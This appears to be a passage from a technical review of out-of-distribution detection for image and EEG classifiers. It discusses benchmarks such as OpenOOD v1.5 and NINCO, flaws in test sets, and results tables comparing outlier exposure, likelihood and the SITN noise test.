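Even these figures overstate how well a deployed detector would work, because the 9.5% is an average of false-alarm rates at eight thresholds, one for each test set. A deployed detector has a single threshold, at which it will catch a different share of each kind of outlier.

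A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Here, finding one outlier takes about 100 unnecessary checks, which is worthwhile if missing an outlier does more harm than making those checks. Lu and colleagues include the consequences of errors and the delay before detection among the criteria for judging anomaly detectors in practice.

When outliers are common, the inputs a detector accepts are a greater concern than the ones it flags. Suppose 70% of DNA fragments come from unknown bacteria, which is within the range that Ren and colleagues cite. Their likelihood ratio has an FPR80 of 47.4%. If that figure treats OOD fragments as the positives, the detector flags 47.4% of in-distribution fragments when its threshold is set to catch 80% of OOD ones. About 80% of the flagged fragments are then OOD, but so are about 47% of the accepted fragments.

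### OpenOOD v1.5

Published results are hard to compare when each paper chooses its own networks and test sets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) address this in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark with common training settings, validation outliers and test sets:

| Task data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
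| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains ImageNet-like classes that are difficult to tell from the known ones. For the ImageNet tasks, the benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" version, which counts corrupted and restyled images of known classes as in-distribution. In this version, flagging a drawing of a known animal is an error.

The benchmark's 2023 results for outlier exposure can be set beside the best of the six outlier-free scores in Järve and colleagues' 2025 comparison. These are AUROCs:

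| Task data | Outlier exposure, near | Best outlier-free score, near | Outlier exposure, far | Best outlier-free score, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 90.6% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 81.1% | 81.4% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.8% | 83.7% | 89.0% | 93.9% |

Outlier exposure leads on near OOD in all three tasks, but on far OOD only for CIFAR-10. Its near-OOD lead is partly due to the auxiliary outliers and some of the near-OOD test images both coming from ImageNet. The 2026 results are consistent with this. Wan and colleagues reported a small gain over MSP on ImageNet-200, and Mahalanobis++ performed best in Shen and colleagues' ImageNet test.

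Bomatter and Gouk object that leaderboards often allow methods trained on outliers and mostly test for new classes. A detector can therefore rank highly without evidence that it can detect a faulty sensor or a processing error.

### Known classes among the test outliers

A test set also gives misleading results if some of its "outliers" show known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, found this problem in most of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet. In some, more than half the images contained an object from an ImageNet class.

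Such images can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose half the images in an outlier test set show known classes. A detector that uses only image content separates the real outliers from ordinary task images perfectly but cannot separate the other half, so its AUROC is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. A second detector that responds only to the test set's photographic style separates both halves with an AUROC of 80%. The second detector ranks higher, although it is worse at recognising new classes and would wrongly flag many images of known classes.

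Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein made a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images from 64 classes. They checked each image for known objects. Its results are reported by class, so they also show which outliers a detector misses.

The time-series benchmark of Lunardi and colleagues seems to have a similar fault. Two of its datasets, Worms and WormsTwoClass, each have 181 training series and 77 test series of length 900. They appear to be the same recordings with two sets of labels, so no detector should be able to separate them, yet the benchmark treats each as near OOD for the other. A designer can look for such cases by inspecting the test outliers that the detector scores as most in-distribution.

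### Plant disease images

The 2026 study *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested detectors on photographs of apple leaves. The task was to tell healthy leaves from four diseases, with 8,527 training images. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set chosen because ImageNet classifiers make confident mistakes on it. These are the AUROCs for three sets of test outliers, with classification accuracy averaged over the five classes:

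| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy margin loss | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Explicit OOD class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

An explicit OOD class (a reject class) did far better than outlier exposure, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found the reverse in 2018. Both methods trained on the same 1,600 images, known to be outliers, yet the study treats the explicit class as an approximate upper bound on the grounds that it has access to labelled outliers from the start.

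The two methods differ in other ways that could explain the gap. The network with the OOD class started from ImageNet weights, while outlier exposure started from a network already fine-tuned on leaves. That fine-tuned network may have lost features useful for recognising cars and flowers. The network with the OOD class also used separate yes-or-no outputs, which improved detection considerably even without outliers. A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting weights and the same loss for the known classes.

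The flowers are also a fairly easy near-OOD test, because a new leaf disease would look much more like the training data. The study removed rarer classes and leaves with several diseases from the original dataset. A single researcher carried it out with small tuning runs, and it reports the AUROC for MSP on flowers as 41.5% in the table but 58% in the text. These nearly sum to 100%, so one may have the sign of the score reversed.

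On the study's small dataset, training from scratch with outlier exposure did not converge stably, although on CIFAR-10 it had worked better than fine-tuning. With a high learning rate and a large outlier weight, the classifier became uncertain about the leaves as well as the outliers. Stable training required a low learning rate and a warm-up period on classification.

### EEG recordings

Bomatter and Gouk tested detectors on electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their larger dataset covers more than 2,300 people, and the classifier's task is to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. They made outliers by altering the test recordings to imitate faults such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes. Each outlier had an unaltered counterpart, so differences between patients could not affect the comparison.

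They trained a classifier and a flow-based generative model on the unaltered recordings. Some of the AUROCs were:

| Change to the recording | MSP | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 38.3% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% |
| Two channels swapped | 54.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% | 52.1% | 75.4% |
| Different reference electrode | 51.7% | 85.1% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 99.8% |
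| Slow signals below 8 Hz removed | 44.6% | 28.5% | 36.7% | 54.6% | 87.2% |
| Fast signals above 15 Hz removed | 51.1% | 54.1% | 1.6% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

The likelihood's AUROC ranged from 1.6% to 95.0%. The likelihood did worst on recordings without fast signals, which are smoother and so easier to predict. The segments with the highest likelihood were completely flat. This is the same reversal as with house numbers. For recordings with the wrong sampling rate, the reversal got worse as the training set grew.

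SITN, the noise test that Bomatter and Gouk developed with a colleague, had the highest AUROC for every alteration of this dataset. On a second dataset of 1,122 people, used for dementia diagnosis, another score based on the generative model did better in several tests. The study did not include a likelihood ratio, so it does not show whether a background model would correct the preference for smooth recordings. It also tested only covariate shifts, and a detector designed to find new classes is unlikely to do well on those.

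Bomatter and Gouk then measured whether rejecting inputs made the remaining predictions more accurate. The classifier was right on 80.5% of ordinary segments, but on only 67.5% when half the segments had the wrong sampling rate:

| Rejection rule | Segments accepted from the mixture | Accuracy on accepted segments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| MSP | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 49.5% | 80.7% |
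| Both | 43.7% | 84.1% |

For MSP, they converted the score to an estimated probability that the prediction was correct and rejected segments where it was below 60%. On unaltered segments alone, this raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, while SITN raised it only to 80.8%. MSP therefore found difficult cases among familiar recordings and SITN unfamiliar recordings, so a system can benefit from using both with separate thresholds.

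An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong prediction. In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on one person's EEG to tell whether that person was imagining moving their left or right hand. SITN rated the recordings of all eight other participants as more unusual than the first person's. The classifier was much less accurate on six of them, but it was more accurate on the other two than on the first person.
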